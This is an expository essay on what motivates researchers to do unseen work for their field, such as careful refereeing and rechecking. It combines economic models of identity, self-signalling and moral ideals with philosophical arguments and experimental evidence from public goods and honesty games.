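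The row from 0.45 to 0.90 matters most for a research field. Two fields with identical people could still behave differently if a researcher who skims learns something unwelcome about himself in one field, but skimming is normal in the other. In the bottom row, the indifferent type gives up 0.95 every month and learns nothing about his type, because he would have given the day whichever type he was. He gives it only because he would learn something bad about himself by keeping it. This leaves him worse off, but his colleagues still benefit from his work.

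### An ideal that depends on what everyone should do

In the models so far, the ideal is whatever the category prescribes, which may have little to do with the good of the field. Brekke, Kverndokk and Nyborg (2003), in *An Economic Model of Moral Motivation*, instead define the ideal as the contribution that would be best for society if everyone made it. In their model, people want to see themselves as socially responsible, and they judge themselves by comparing what they do with this ideal.

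In the version of the field of 100 where each further day of checking is worth a little less than the one before, the field benefits most from about 80 days a month, so a researcher who asks what everyone should do arrives at 0.8 of a day each. Suppose a full day of checking lowers her well-being by 1, ignoring her own small share of the benefit, and falling short by *s* of a day lowers it by 2*s*² through her self-image. She works until a little more effort would lower her well-being as much as the better self-image would raise it, which happens when she is a quarter of a day short. She gives 0.55 of a day, and if everyone is like her, the field gets 55 days.

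Small shortfalls barely hurt in this example, so everyone falls somewhat short. In Akerlof and Kranton's formula, each unit of shortfall hurts equally, so a person facing a constant cost either meets the ideal in full or ignores it.

A researcher who follows the moral ideal gives her 0.55 of a day whatever she believes about her colleagues. She doesn't have to estimate how many of them are already checking, as a researcher who cares about results does. This is the motive's most useful feature when nobody can see what others contribute.

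Her contribution does change when the amount of work left for volunteers changes. If a funder hires professionals to do ten days of checking, the ideal contribution falls to 0.7 of a day per volunteer. Each cuts back to 0.45 of a day, and the field still gets 55 days in total. Brekke and colleagues point out that a policy can influence people through the ideal as well as through their costs, so an economic incentive may lower voluntary contributions. They found that survey data on recycling and voluntary community work were consistent with their predictions.

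### Where the predictions differ

| Motive | In a larger field | When nobody can see | When the cost rises | When the work does less good | When it is unclear what counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern for the result | A smaller share gives | No change | Fewer give | Fewer give | Little change |
| Warm glow | No direct change | No change | Fewer give | No direct change | Little change |
| Social image | Weaker if people are harder to recognise | Disappears | Fewer give, but giving impresses more | Changes only if others can tell | Weaker |
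| Fixed ideal | No direct change | No change | Fewer give | No direct change | Weaker if people can lower the ideal |
| Self-signalling | No direct change | Works, and may be stronger | Fewer give, but giving proves more | No direct change | Weaker |
| Moral ideal | Each person's ideal share may fall | No change | The ideal falls too | The ideal falls | Weaker if people misjudge what is best |

Concern for the result and a fixed ideal differ most clearly in how they respond to group size. In the example with diminishing returns, 61 of 100 researchers with a weight of 0.5 gave the day. In a field of 1,000 with the same checking to do and the same benefit to each person, only about 97 would, or fewer than one in ten. A researcher with a fixed ideal doesn't consider how many others are giving, so the share who contribute stays roughly the same. The moral ideal responds more like concern for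 the result. A field of 1,000 would do best with about 98 days of checking in total, so each person's ideal would fall from 0.8 of a day to about 0.1.

Social image depends on others seeing the contribution, while the other identity-based motives mostly do not, but visibility may also interfere with self-signalling. A referee who expects colleagues to praise a careful review learns less about himself from writing one than he would if the review were anonymous, because the praise gives even someone indifferent to the work a reason to be careful.

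Raising the net cost of contributing discourages some people, but it gives those who still contribute stronger evidence that they care. Suppose *λ* is 0.6 and the researcher initially thinks he is equally likely to be either type. At a net cost of 0.95, only the caring type gives the day, so a researcher who gives it becomes certain that he cares. At a net cost of 0.4, the indifferent type would also give the day about half the time, so a researcher who gave it would be only two-thirds sure that he cared.

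Perhaps the most worrying difference is in how people respond to the usefulness of the work. Suppose software improves so much that a day of manual checking gives each researcher 0.005 instead of 0.05. The total benefit is now 0.5, which is less than the 1 unit that the day costs. A researcher who cares about results stops, even if she values her colleagues' gains as much as her own, and the moral ideal falls to zero. But someone who would lose 1 by failing to act like a careful researcher carries on, because the net cost of checking is only 0.995. Her insensitivity to the work's usefulness helps sustain her effort when nobody is watching, but it can also keep her doing work that is no longer needed.

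### Excuses, forgetting and cheap substitutes

An identity-based motive depends on how people judge themselves, so it weakens when they judge leniently. Researchers have many opportunities to do so. A referee who did not check an appendix can tell himself, sometimes correctly, that it was outside his expertise or that a grant deadline left him no choice.

Even a genuine excuse can reduce contributions. Take the caring researcher with a *λ* of 0.6, who gives the day when keeping it would prove that he doesn't care. Suppose an unavoidable deadline prevents him from giving it in half of all months, and he later forgets which months those were. A month without checking is then only weak evidence that he doesn't care, since even a caring type would have many of them. If he initially thought he was equally likely to be either type, after such a month he puts the chance that he cares at one in three.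 Giving the day raises this to certainty, a gain of two-thirds of *λ*, or 0.4. That is less than the 0.45 he would give up, so he keeps the day even in the months when he is free.

Forgetting has a similar effect. Self-signalling requires him to forget his motives but remember his actions, and he has no public record to remind him of an anonymous review or a private recheck. If he has only a 70 per cent chance of remembering what he did, and otherwise returns to his starting belief, the gain from giving the day falls from 0.6 to 0.42, so he again keeps it. Selective memory weakens the incentive further. If he remembers his careful reviews but forgets the hasty ones, giving the day raises his belief only from a half to certainty, a gain of 0.3. A perfectly rational person would be suspicious of the gaps in his memory, but people who remember selectively presumably don't look for them.

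Some acts also satisfy an identity without serving the goal. Suppose a researcher values a day of her time at 0.95 and would lose 1 in self-image by doing nothing for the reliability of her field. She therefore gives the day to checking, which is worth 5 to the field. Then somebody circulates a pledge to support careful science. Signing takes a few minutes, worth 0.02, and reduces her self-image loss from 1 to 0.9. If she signs and keeps the day, she loses 0.92 in total, which is less than the 0.95 she would lose by giving the day. She therefore signs instead of checking, and the field loses the 5.

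A strict self-signaller would learn nothing about himself from signing the pledge, because an indifferent type would sign it too. The pledge is more dangerous for someone who takes the signature at face value, or whose colleagues see signing as part of being a careful researcher. In the machine shop, part of being a good operator was starting one job before clocking off the previous one, which helped operators meet their targets on paper. Members of a research group could take the same pride in a completed checklist and feel no loss over the checks they had skipped.

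## Is it rational to contribute because of the kind of person one wants to be?

If a researcher would lose more than 0.95 in self-respect by keeping the day for herself, she does better to give it. Economists usually call a choice rational when it serves a person's preferences, whatever those are, so by their standard her choice is rational. A sceptical colleague could still ask why she should go on caring, since she would be 0.95 better off if she could stop caring and kept the day.

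Philosophers and economists have suggested several reasons for a researcher to contribute even when no one can observe it. She can say that careful work is worth doing for its own sake, or that her choice is evidence of what people like her will do. She can also say that she is choosing a rule to follow or a kind of person to be, and not just how to spend one day.

### Careful work as an end in itself

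In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that people value some acts for what they stand for. He called this value symbolic utility. To a researcher, reading an anonymous manuscript closely may stand for being careful. If so, the reading has some of the value she places on being careful. If that value is more than 0.95 to her, she should spend the day reading it.

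An obvious objection is that this merely adds a preference. A referee who skims could claim that skimming symbolizes his refusal to work unpaid for publishers, and his choice would be just as rational. Once the symbolic value is included in a contributor's payoffs, contributing is the better option for her. She is then no longer in a Prisoner's Dilemma, so Nozick has not shown that it is rational to cooperate in one.

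Nozick replied that what an act symbolises depends on the alternatives to it. Suppose her university starts paying researchers 1 unit for the day spent checking. The same checking no longer stands for putting care ahead of her career, because she no longer loses anything by doing it. If she simply liked checking, she would value it as much as before. The example shows that symbolic utility is more than a fixed bonus for a particular act, but not that she ought to value what the act stands for.

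Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue* (1981) offers a better answer to the sceptic. MacIntyre imagines an adult who bribes a child with sweets to play chess. As long as the child wants only the sweets, it has every reason to cheat if it can get away with it. Once the child enjoys the analysis and imagination that chess calls for, cheating would defeat only the child. MacIntyre calls these enjoyments goods internal to a practice and the sweets external goods. His practices include academic disciplines, where credit is an external good and understanding why a result holds is an internal one. A referee who wants to know whether a proof works has to read it carefully, even if the editor couldn't tell that they had only skimmed it.

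On this view, the researcher's reason to check is more than a personal taste, because she learned from other researchers what good checking is and can be wrong about it. *Does MacIntyre's Moral Sociology Presuppose a Personalist Moral Psychology?* (2022) explains that a practice's standards partly define it. Someone who moves rooks diagonally isn't playing chess, and someone who cheats is playing it only in a marginal sense, even if nobody can detect the cheating.

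The same article points out two limits to this argument. One is that people can take part in a practice to succeed rather than to excel. Its example is an American football team accused of spying on an opponent's strategy. The team may have missed the point of the game, but it was still playing football, and the argument gives a team that wants only to win no reason to stop spying. A laboratory that wants papers more than understanding is in the same position.

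The other limit is that the standards cover only the practice itself. A chess player can be scrupulous at the board and still refuse to help other players improve. A mathematician might check her own proofs carefully and skim everyone else's. Internal goods therefore give researchers a good reason to recheck their own results and a weaker one to referee. They give the chemist hardly any reason to leave out her dangerous detail, since a complete account better serves the internal goods of chemistry.

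The article draws on the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who thinks that people working together form a "we" and feel obliged to it because they could lose their standing within it. A referee who saw the whole field as a joint undertaking might feel the same obligation when reviewing other people's manuscripts.

It is hard to tell from behaviour whether someone is following a moral rule or a preference. Gavassa Pérez (2022), in *Moral Rules and Social Preferences in Co-operation Problems*, asked subjects to rate the morality of various contributions to a public good, and used each subject's ratings to predict their contribution. A rule of avoiding blameworthy acts was among the best explanations of their choices, but so were two ordinary preferences, dislike of inequality and concern for whoever is worst off.

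### What her choice says about her colleagues

The researcher's colleagues had much the same training as she did and face the same temptation, so if she gives the day, that is some evidence that they will too. Under evidential decision theory, she should count this evidence, because the value of an act depends on how good the outcome is likely to be, given that she performs it. Under causal decision theory, the value depends only on what the act would cause.

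Suppose each colleague's chance of giving the day is *p* if she gives hers and *q* if she doesn't. By the evidential standard she should give it if

0.05 × 99 × (*p* − *q*) > 0.95,

that is, if *p* is more than about 19 percentage points higher than *q*. With chances of 60 and 40 per cent, she can expect 2.02 if she gives the day and 1.98 if she keeps it.

A causal decision theorist would reply that her colleagues' choices do not depend on hers, so keeping the day is still her dominant strategy. The figures of 2.02 and 1.98 describe two fields she might belong to, and giving up a day can't move her from one to the other. Nozick thought few people are entirely confident in either theory and proposed giving weight to both. If she weights the two theories equally, the required gap rises from 19 points to about 38.

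People do seem to reason evidentially at times. In *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, Quattrone and Tversky (1984) had 38 undergraduates hold a forearm in circulating cold water before and after exercise. Some were told that people with a long life expectancy tolerate the cold better after exercise, and others that they tolerate it less well. On the second trial, the students' tolerance shifted in the direction they had been told was a good sign, even though changing how long they kept an arm in cold water would not lengthen their lives.

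Their second experiment, with 315 undergraduates, was about voting. Wikisum's *Quattrone and Tversky*, old student notes that come with a warning not to rely on them, describes the design. The students imagined supporting one of two parties, each with 4 million supporters, in a state that also had 4 million independents. Some read that the independents would decide the election. Others read that the independents would split evenly, so the party with the better turnout among its supporters would win. One vote had the same causal effect in both versions, but only in the second could a student take her own decision to vote as a sign that her side would win. More students said they would vote in that version. One objection in the notes is that people may not behave in a real election as they say they would in an imaginary one.

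A causal decision theorist can accept these findings and call the behaviour a mistake. In the cold-water experiment, the effort also undermines the evidence, because if anyone who wants a good diagnosis can hold out longer, holding out longer is weak evidence about the heart. Most of the students denied having tried to change their tolerance. Quattrone and Tversky thought that many of them believed their own denial but also believed, without being aware of it, that they had tried. Mele (1998), in *Real Self-Deception*, argues that the second belief is unnecessary, because the wish for a good result could have affected what the students did without their recognising it at any level. On either account, they could take comfort from the result only by overlooking their own effort.

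Later research is consistent with this. In an experiment reported in *Effort denial in self-deception*, women changed their pain tolerance in a direction presented as a sign of good skin in future, but their reports of how hard they had tried suggested the opposite. Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, argue that people deceive themselves in this way by treating something they did as something they observed, and that they can do so only when the situation is vague enough. Referees have less room for this because they know they control whether they read an appendix, whereas most people think their pain threshold is beyond their control.

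This doesn't refute the evidential argument for giving the day, since a deliberate choice can still be evidence of how similar people will choose. But by the time the researcher is ready to decide, she knows her own inclinations and reasons, and she can probably infer from them most of what her choice could show about her colleagues. The gap between *p* and *q* may then be far smaller than 19 points.

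The causal objection does not apply to self-signalling. If a researcher gives a day to the shared goal because she will think better of herself afterwards, her act causes that benefit. Causal decision theorists think it is a mistake to count her colleagues' days as though hers had produced them.

### Choosing as if for everyone

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter thought that sufficiently rational people could do better. He argued in *Scientific American* in 1983 that if they all face the same problem and know that they all reason equally well, they must reach the same answer. Each should therefore choose the answer that is best when everybody chooses it. He called this superrationality. In the field of 100, each person gets 4 if everyone gives the day and nothing if no one does, so superrational people would all give it.

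Hofstadter tested superrationality on twenty acquaintances, who each chose once whether to cooperate with all the others in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The six who cooperated received 15 dollars each, and the fourteen who defected received 43. If all twenty had cooperated, each would have received 57. Superrationality requires confidence that the others are superrational too, and in this group that confidence would have been misplaced.

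The economist John Roemer drops the claim that others will necessarily choose alike. In what he calls Kantian optimisation, a person asks which action she would most like everyone to take. Her preferences may be entirely selfish. Roemer changes only which outcomes she compares, whereas Nozick adds to her payoffs. In the version of the field with diminishing returns, she chooses 0.8 of a day, the same as the moral ideal in Brekke and colleagues' model.

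Roemer proposes another test for people in different circumstances. A set of contributions passes if nobody would want everyone's contribution to rise or fall by the same proportion. This lets a busy clinician give less than a professor on sabbatical. But a researcher who can't see what her colleagues give can't tell whether the field passes. Roemer also thinks that people reason this way only if they trust that enough others will too.

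Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull (2013) allow for people who are only partly Kantian. Someone they call *homo moralis* puts a weight of 1 − *κ* on her own payoff from what people actually do, and a weight of *κ* on the payoff she would get if everyone did as she does. When she chooses *x* and the other person chooses *y*, her utility is

*U*<sub>*κ*</sub>(*x*, *y*) = (1 − *κ*) *π*(*x*, *y*) + *κ* *π*(*x*, *x*),

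where *π* is her material payoff. At *κ* = 0 she is selfish, and at *κ* = 1 she considers only what would happen if everyone acted alike.

To apply this to the field of 100, let *y* stand for what the other 99 do, and suppose that *k* of them contribute. Then:

- Giving the day is worth (1 − *κ*) × (0.05 × (*k* + 1) − 1) + 4*κ*.
- Keeping it is worth (1 − *κ*) × 0.05 × *k*, since she would get nothing if everyone kept theirs.

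The difference is 4.95*κ* − 0.95, so she gives the day if *κ* is above about 0.19, whatever *k* is. The threshold is the same for an altruist, who counts a fraction of the 4.95 that her day gives to her 99 colleagues. *Homo moralis* counts the same fraction of the 4.95 that she would receive if all 99 did as she does. With constant returns, these two amounts are always equal.

An altruist and a *homo moralis* behave differently when returns diminish. Suppose each researcher can give up to a day of checking, and compare an altruist who puts a weight of 0.5 on each colleague's benefit with a *homo moralis* whose *κ* is 0.5. The altruist gives a full day if she believes her colleagues are supplying 20 days between them, but nothing if she believes they are supplying 70. The *homo moralis* gives about 0.61 of a day in both cases, because she mainly considers what would happen if everyone gave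 as much as she does.

If everybody has accurate beliefs about how much checking the others do, a field of such *homines morales* does about 61 days of checking, as would a field of altruists. If everybody wrongly believes that the others are supplying 70 days, the *homines morales* still do about 61, whereas the altruists would do none.

Few people seem to be this steady, though. In Gavassa Pérez's two-person social dilemma, each token a subject contributed cost her 1 and returned 0.6 to each player. With these payoffs, a *homo moralis* with *κ* above two-thirds contributes everything and one with a lower *κ* contributes nothing, whatever the other player does. Gavassa Pérez found some free riders, but most of the others were conditional cooperators, who contribute more when their partners do.

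### Choosing a character

A researcher who universalises gives up 0.95 because of what would happen if everyone did the same. The philosopher David Gauthier tried to show that she could gain by being a cooperative person even if she cared only about herself. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986) he compared "straightforward maximisers", who take whatever advantage they can, with "constrained maximisers", who cooperate with people they expect to cooperate in return. Constrained maximisers pass up some chances to cheat, but other people are more willing to cooperate with them.

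Suppose pairs of researchers check each other's results before publication, and neither can see how carefully the other checks. A careful check lowers the checker's payoff by 1 and raises the colleague's by 3. Half of all researchers are straightforward maximisers, who never check carefully. The rest are constrained maximisers, who check carefully only if they think the colleague is also a constrained maximiser. The table shows each type's expected payoff from a pairing.

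| Chance of judging a colleague's character correctly | Constrained maximiser | Straightforward maximiser |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 67% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0 |

Being disposed to cooperate can be rational even if nobody sees the work, but only if people can judge character considerably better than chance. Gauthier assumed they can, and described people as "translucent", neither transparent nor opaque. If people can only guess at each other's character, the straightforward maximiser does better than someone disposed to cooperate.

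Even when a character is worth having, acting on it may not be rational. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the example of a man who takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that a robber's threats have no effect on him. It is rational for him to take the drug, even though he then acts irrationally under its influence. Similarly, a researcher might be wise to become someone who always checks carefully, yet have no reason to check a given result once her colleague has done his share. Gauthier answered that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is rational to act on it, but many philosophers disagree.

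The economist Robert Frank avoided this difficulty in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) by treating emotions as commitments. Someone who would feel guilty about skimming has a reason to be careful at the moment of decision, and her guilt works like Akerlof and Kranton's loss of self-image. Frank argued that such people can still prosper because emotions show in faces, voices and behaviour and are hard to fake, so others can recognise these people and choose them as partners. In experiments by Frank and his colleagues, students who had talked for half an hour predicted better than chance whether the others would cooperate.

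Colleagues can tell that a scientist is careful even when they don't see much of her careful work. A laboratory head who has worked with a postdoc for three years has some idea of how carefully she refereed a paper last weekend. If her character brings her jobs and collaborations worth more than 0.95 a month, she gains overall, although she loses 0.95 on each hidden day. But a colleague who was careful only when others could see would do better still, so Frank's argument depends on how hard that is to do.

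People outside philosophy disagree about this too. In the comments on the forum post *Morality as “Coordination”, vs “Do-Gooding”*, one reader argued that people who recalculate each time whether to keep cooperating seem manipulative, so cooperation needs some value of its own. Another replied that a good calculation would already include the loss of trust, and that a calculating person may do best by appearing more committed than she is.

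If a researcher's character is as well hidden as her work, nobody can reward her for either. She will still give the day to the shared goal if she would already feel guilty about not doing so, but she has no selfish reason to become a person who feels that guilt. Gauthier's and Frank's arguments therefore fail in the situation where a field most needs her to be careful.

Alger and Weibull found that moral preferences can spread even when nobody can detect them, provided that people with similar preferences tend to end up together. Suppose every researcher has 99 colleagues. Careful researchers work in subfields where 65 per cent of their colleagues give the day, because they learned from the same teachers, and careless researchers work in subfields where 40 per cent do. The careful researchers then end up about 0.29 better off on average. This may help to explain how carefulness survives,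 but it gives no single researcher a selfish reason to be careful, because a careful researcher who turned careless and stayed in the same subfield would still gain 0.95.

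## What do experiments show about people who contribute unseen?

Economists have mainly used public goods games to study how many people act carefully when nobody can reward or blame them. These games are small-stakes versions of the field of 100. Each player receives some money and privately decides how much to put into a shared account. The experimenter then increases the amount in the account and divides it equally among all the players, whatever each one gave.

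### Giving when only the total is visible

Andreoni and Petrie (2004), in *Public goods experiments without confidentiality*, ran a typical version at the University of Wisconsin. Students in groups of five received 20 tokens a round. Each token was worth 2 cents to a student who kept it, or 1 cent to each of the five group members if she gave it. Giving a token therefore left the giver 1 cent worse off and the other four a total of 4 cents better off. A selfish player should give nothing, but a player who values the others' gains at more than a quarter of her own should give everything. That threshold is close to the 0.19 required in the field of 100.

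When players learned only their group's total, they gave 30 per cent of their tokens on average. Earlier experiments that Andreoni and Petrie cite had found 33 and 36 per cent. Giving fell over time, to 18 per cent in the last of eight rounds with the same group. In the earlier experiments, it had ended at about 11 per cent.

Contributions decline partly because many contributors respond to what others give. In *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?* (2001), Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr had 44 students in Zurich play the game once, in anonymous groups of four. Each student filled in a table with how much she would give for every possible average contribution by the other three. The table set the actual contribution of one randomly chosen player in each group, so the answers could affect how much money students earned.

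Half of the students were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. About 30 per cent gave nothing, no matter how much the others gave. Another 14 per cent gave more as the others gave more, but only up to a point, and then gave less. The rest followed no clear pattern. Because the game had only one round, the conditional cooperators could not have been trying to earn favours later.

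A mixture like this can make giving decline without anybody becoming more selfish. Suppose 30 of 100 people never give and the other 70 exactly match last month's average. If the average starts at half of what people could give, it falls to 35 per cent the next month and about 25 per cent the month after. The conditional cooperators in Zurich also tended to give a little less than the average they were matching, which would speed up the fall. Giving usually declines more slowly than in this example, so most players must do more than copy the last round's average.

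Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, observed a slow decline in contributions in groups that saw only their total. They analysed the choices of 236 people recruited online. Each group consisted of three people and a computer program, which the instructions presented as either a human or an AI player. Everyone had 100 tokens a round for ten rounds and got back 0.375 of a token for each one they gave. Contributions started at roughly 40 to 50 tokens and ended at about 30 to 40. People gave more after the others had given more, but they also tended to stick to what they had given before.

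The program always gave everything, always gave nothing, or matched the group's previous average. Neither its behaviour nor its label detectably changed what people gave. Even when the program gave nothing, people did not give detectably less, perhaps because the total combined its contribution with those of two other players. The study was too small to detect subtle effects of the program's behaviour, and about 19 per cent of participants said they had doubted the description of their group.

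The players were responding to a fairly accurate idea of what others had given. Their median estimate was 40.8 tokens, and the true median was 41.0. Researchers who never learn their field's total have to guess, and nothing corrects them if they guess wrong. The players also rated a contribution of 75 tokens as just as acceptable as one of 100, so they held each other to a lower standard than would have been best for the group.

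### What changes when others can see

Mutzner and colleagues had no comparison group in which players could see who gave what, but Andreoni and Petrie ran some sessions in which the screen showed players' photographs, their individual contributions, or both.

| What players saw, besides the total | Share of tokens given | Decisions to give nothing | Decisions to give everything |
|---|---|---|---|
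| Nothing more | 30% | 40% | 7% |
| Individual amounts | 27% | 46% | 10% |
| Photographs | 40% | 22% | 12% |
| Each person's amount below their photograph | 48% | 22% | 20% |

Photographs and amounts together raised average giving by 59 per cent, but neither had a statistically reliable effect alone. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the figures for players who saw only the total come from one session of 20 students, who also influenced one another.

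Andreoni and Petrie called players "laggards" if they regularly gave five tokens or fewer in the first round with a new group. When players saw amounts without faces (the second row of the table), 38 per cent of them were laggards. In most groups laggards outnumbered the people who regularly started high, and the remaining players in those groups gave less. When the screen linked amounts to faces, only 5 per cent of players were laggards. Publishing anonymous statistics showing that some members of a field do nothing might therefore discourage the others without shaming anybody.

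Players wanted credit for what they gave. In another version of the game, they could give to either of two shared accounts with identical payoffs. One showed each person's contribution under their photograph, and the other showed only the total. Players put 53 per cent of their tokens into the first and 3 per cent into the second. One player warned against giving anonymously because "people will assume you put them in RED", the private account.

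Some players nevertheless gave more than they needed to get credit. In another version, the screen showed only whether each person had given 0 to 14 tokens or 15 to 20. Players gave exactly 15 in 32 per cent of decisions, up from 12 per cent, as one would expect if they wanted to reach the higher category with the fewest tokens. But they still gave all 20 in about 20 per cent of decisions, although the last five tokens earned no extra recognition. Andreoni and Petrie took this as a sign that some people have an internal motive to give.

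Showing what each person contributes can increase giving even when players cannot be recognised outside the laboratory. In *Doing Good in the Digital World*, Guo (2023) had groups of four play 32 rounds, and identified the members to each other by a photograph, a cartoon avatar they had designed, or a random number. Groups that saw each person's contribution with their photograph gave 68 per cent more than groups that saw only totals. Showing contributions with an avatar or a number raised giving just as much. Nobody could use a random number to find a free rider afterwards, so fear of punishment outside the game is an unlikely explanation. Guo found signs of reciprocity instead. Players gave more after learning that others had given more than they had, and less after seeing somebody give nothing.

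Anonymity also reduced cooperation in a more lifelike task. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 120 people played a computer game called Clean Up in groups of five. Players score by collecting apples, but the apples stop growing unless somebody leaves the orchard to clean a polluted river. In the identifiable version, each player had a different colour and everyone could see how much the others had recently cleaned. In the anonymous version, the other players looked alike and each person could see only their own cleaning record. Groups cleaned significantly more, and collected more apples, when players were identifiable.

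Reputation may not fully explain this difference. Groups with identifiable players also took turns at the river more often, and groups that took turns did better. A player who can't tell who has just cleaned can't easily tell whose turn it is, so anonymity made cooperation harder to organise as well as to reward. Hughes and colleagues reproduced the human results with a computer model in which players mainly dislike contributing less than the group's average, but they acknowledge that other models might fit too.

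In most of these games people contribute money, whereas a referee contributes effort. *Effect of an Audience in Public Goods Provision* (Filiz-Ozbay and Ozbay, 2013) compared contributions of money and effort among students at the University of Maryland. In the effort version, students in groups of four could each pay 50 cents to see an addition problem, and every correct answer earned each member of the group 25 cents. Some students worked while a stranger who gained nothing from their answers stood behind them and watched. The students also solved problems purely for their own profit, which showed roughly how many they could solve in five minutes.

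| | Nobody watching | A stranger watching |
|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted for the group | 4.25 | 7.95 |
| Problems attempted for oneself | 11.05 | 10.85 |
| Effort for the group, as a share of capacity | 38% | 72% |
| Money given, in the version without effort | 52% | 53% |

In an experiment by Filiz-Ozbay and Ozbay, being watched nearly doubled students' effort for their group, but had no effect on gifts of money or on work for their own profit. They conclude that people do not want to look lazy when their work would help others. This is discouraging for refereeing and rechecking, which nobody watches. Still, 35 of the 44 unwatched students attempted at least one problem for the group, although each correct answer left them 25 cents worse off. When other students played eight rounds, those without an audience gradually did less for the group, while those with one kept up their effort.

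### What a group can learn from anonymous gifts

Visibility increases contributions but makes them harder to interpret, because a selfish person may give generously just to look generous. Hugh-Jones and Reinstein (2009), in *Secret Santa*, argue that a group can learn more about its members from anonymous gifts. Their title refers to the office custom of giving Christmas presents anonymously. Colleagues wondering whether they could rely on each other in a strike learn little from presents with names on them, since people may have given those to win favour. If the anonymous presents are generous too, the office probably contains many generous people.

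The argument matters because conditional cooperators have to judge how many others will contribute. Suppose a dataset that all 100 researchers in the field rely on turns out to be corrupt, and there is no time to monitor who helps to repair it. Selfish researchers will do nothing. Each conditional cooperator will work for a fraction of a day equal to the share of the field she believes is cooperative. If 60 researchers are cooperative and everyone knows it, each of the 60 works 0.6 of a day, for a total of 36 days. If each day of work is worth 0.05 to every researcher, the total is worth 1.8 to each.

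Before the emergency, nobody knows that 60 members are cooperative. The field could find out by asking for volunteers for a small chore and announcing how many people did it, but not who they were. A selfish researcher might do the chore to make the field look more cooperative. The others would then believe that there were 61 cooperative members, and the real 60 would each work 0.61 of a day. That adds 0.6 of a day in total, which is worth 0.03 to her. If the burden of the chore is more than 0.03, she won't do it. Suppose a cooperative researcher values the shared work twice as highly as a selfish one does. Being counted is then worth about 0.06 to the cooperative researcher, so a chore with a burden of 0.04 attracts only cooperative researchers.

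If the field publishes the volunteers' names and excludes everyone else from the benefits, a selfish researcher gains the full 1.83 by doing the chore, because she would otherwise get nothing. The effort required would have to outweigh that gain to deter her, and this would use up about half of what the shared work is worth to a cooperative researcher. An easy public chore attracts both selfish and cooperative people, so the field can't use it to tell them apart.

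In *Anonymous rituals*, Hugh-Jones and Reinstein (2012) prove a general version of this result. Cooperative members do better with an anonymous signal than a public one if selfish members do little harm by sharing in the benefits. If selfish members use up the benefits, it may be worth identifying them and keeping them out. Selfish members do little harm by sharing in a scientific literature, since readers don't use it up. Hugh-Jones and Reinstein use the theory to explain why some churches keep individual donations secret but announce the total, even though anonymity tends to reduce giving.

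Learning how much others really contribute does not always increase cooperation. If conditional cooperators are pessimistic and already plan to do little, good news can raise their contributions a lot, while bad news can hardly lower them. If they are optimistic, bad news may lower contributions more than good news raises them.

In *Exclude the bad actors or learn about the group*, Hugh-Jones and Reinstein (2014) tested the argument in an experiment with 150 people at the University of Jena in Germany. Most of them played a two-stage game 15 times, each time in a new group of five.

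1. Three of the five gave between 0 and 4 units to a small shared account. The other two saw what they had given and could each vote to exclude one of the three from the next stage.
2. All five gave between 0 and 10 units to a larger account, which the experimenters doubled and divided among everyone who had not been excluded.

In the "revealed" version, voters saw each player's number and contribution, so they could exclude the least generous person. In the "anonymous" version, they saw the three contributions without the numbers, so they could only exclude someone at random. In both versions, player numbers changed with every repetition, so nobody could build a lasting reputation.

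The threat of exclusion made people give more at first. In the revealed version, a player who gave nothing in the first stage faced a 72 per cent chance of exclusion, compared with 5 per cent for one who gave all 4 units. First-stage gifts averaged 2.42 units in the revealed version and 2.14 in the anonymous one. In the second stage, where nobody could punish anyone afterwards, people gave less in the revealed version than in the anonymous one, averaging 2.89 units compared with 4.34.

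The experiment also supports the proposed explanation. In the anonymous version, people's first-stage gifts accounted for 31 per cent of the variation in their second-stage gifts, compared with 3 per cent in the revealed version. Players seemed to understand this difference. When Hugh-Jones and Reinstein paid them for accurate predictions in later repetitions, the correlation between predicted and actual gifts was 0.52 in the anonymous version and 0.10 in the revealed one. Players who had seen a generous first stage gave more in the second, and this response continued in later repetitions of the anonymous version but faded in the revealed one.

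The evidence that anonymity raised later giving is weaker than it looks from the averages. Players in the same session affected one another, so the cautious test compares whole sessions, and there were only four full sessions and a shorter pilot. By that test, a difference this large would arise by chance about 8 per cent of the time, or 25 per cent without the pilot. Hugh-Jones and Reinstein acknowledge that the 8 per cent result is only marginally significant. They looked for signs that resentful players had caused the decline in the revealed version and found none. The threat of exclusion could still have weakened some people's willingness to give, an effect known as crowding out.

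Donors to real charities may reason similarly. Michael Peacey and Michael Sanders found that people gave 4 per cent more through the website JustGiving after a large anonymous donation than after a large public one, according to *secret santa*, an article by the Behavioural Insights Team, a British policy consultancy. But donors choose whether to give their names, so the appeals that attract anonymous gifts may differ in other ways from those that attract public ones.

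A research field could use this idea only where someone can measure the total contribution. For the twelve laboratories that pool their data, a clean file is good evidence that some of them are careful, because none could have checked the data just to impress the others. Anonymous work provides no such evidence when its results take ten years to appear.

### Honesty when nobody can check

In a public goods game, the experimenter usually has a record of each player's choice, even if the other players don't. Experiments on private honesty can remove that record. In a common design, participants roll a die in private, report the number, and receive more money for higher numbers. Nobody can prove that a particular person lied, but if far more than a sixth of participants report a six, some of them must have.

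Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond combined 90 studies of this kind in *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (2019), with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On average, participants gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying, and raising the stakes made surprisingly little difference. If a die roll pays between $1 and $6, for example, people who report honestly get $3.50 on average, while people who always report the highest roll get $6. Giving up three-quarters of the $2.50 difference means claiming a little over $4 on average.

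Abeler and colleagues ran new experiments to compare explanations for this result and concluded that people want both to be honest and to be seen as honest, so these participants may not all have valued honesty for its own sake. A participant who reports a six knows that the experimenter may suspect her, even though nobody can prove anything. Concern about how others see them can therefore affect what people do even when their behaviour looks private. The same concern could affect research. An editor may suspect that a referee who sends a two-line report only skimmed the paper, but she is unlikely to suspect one who writes at length about the introduction and ignores the appendix.

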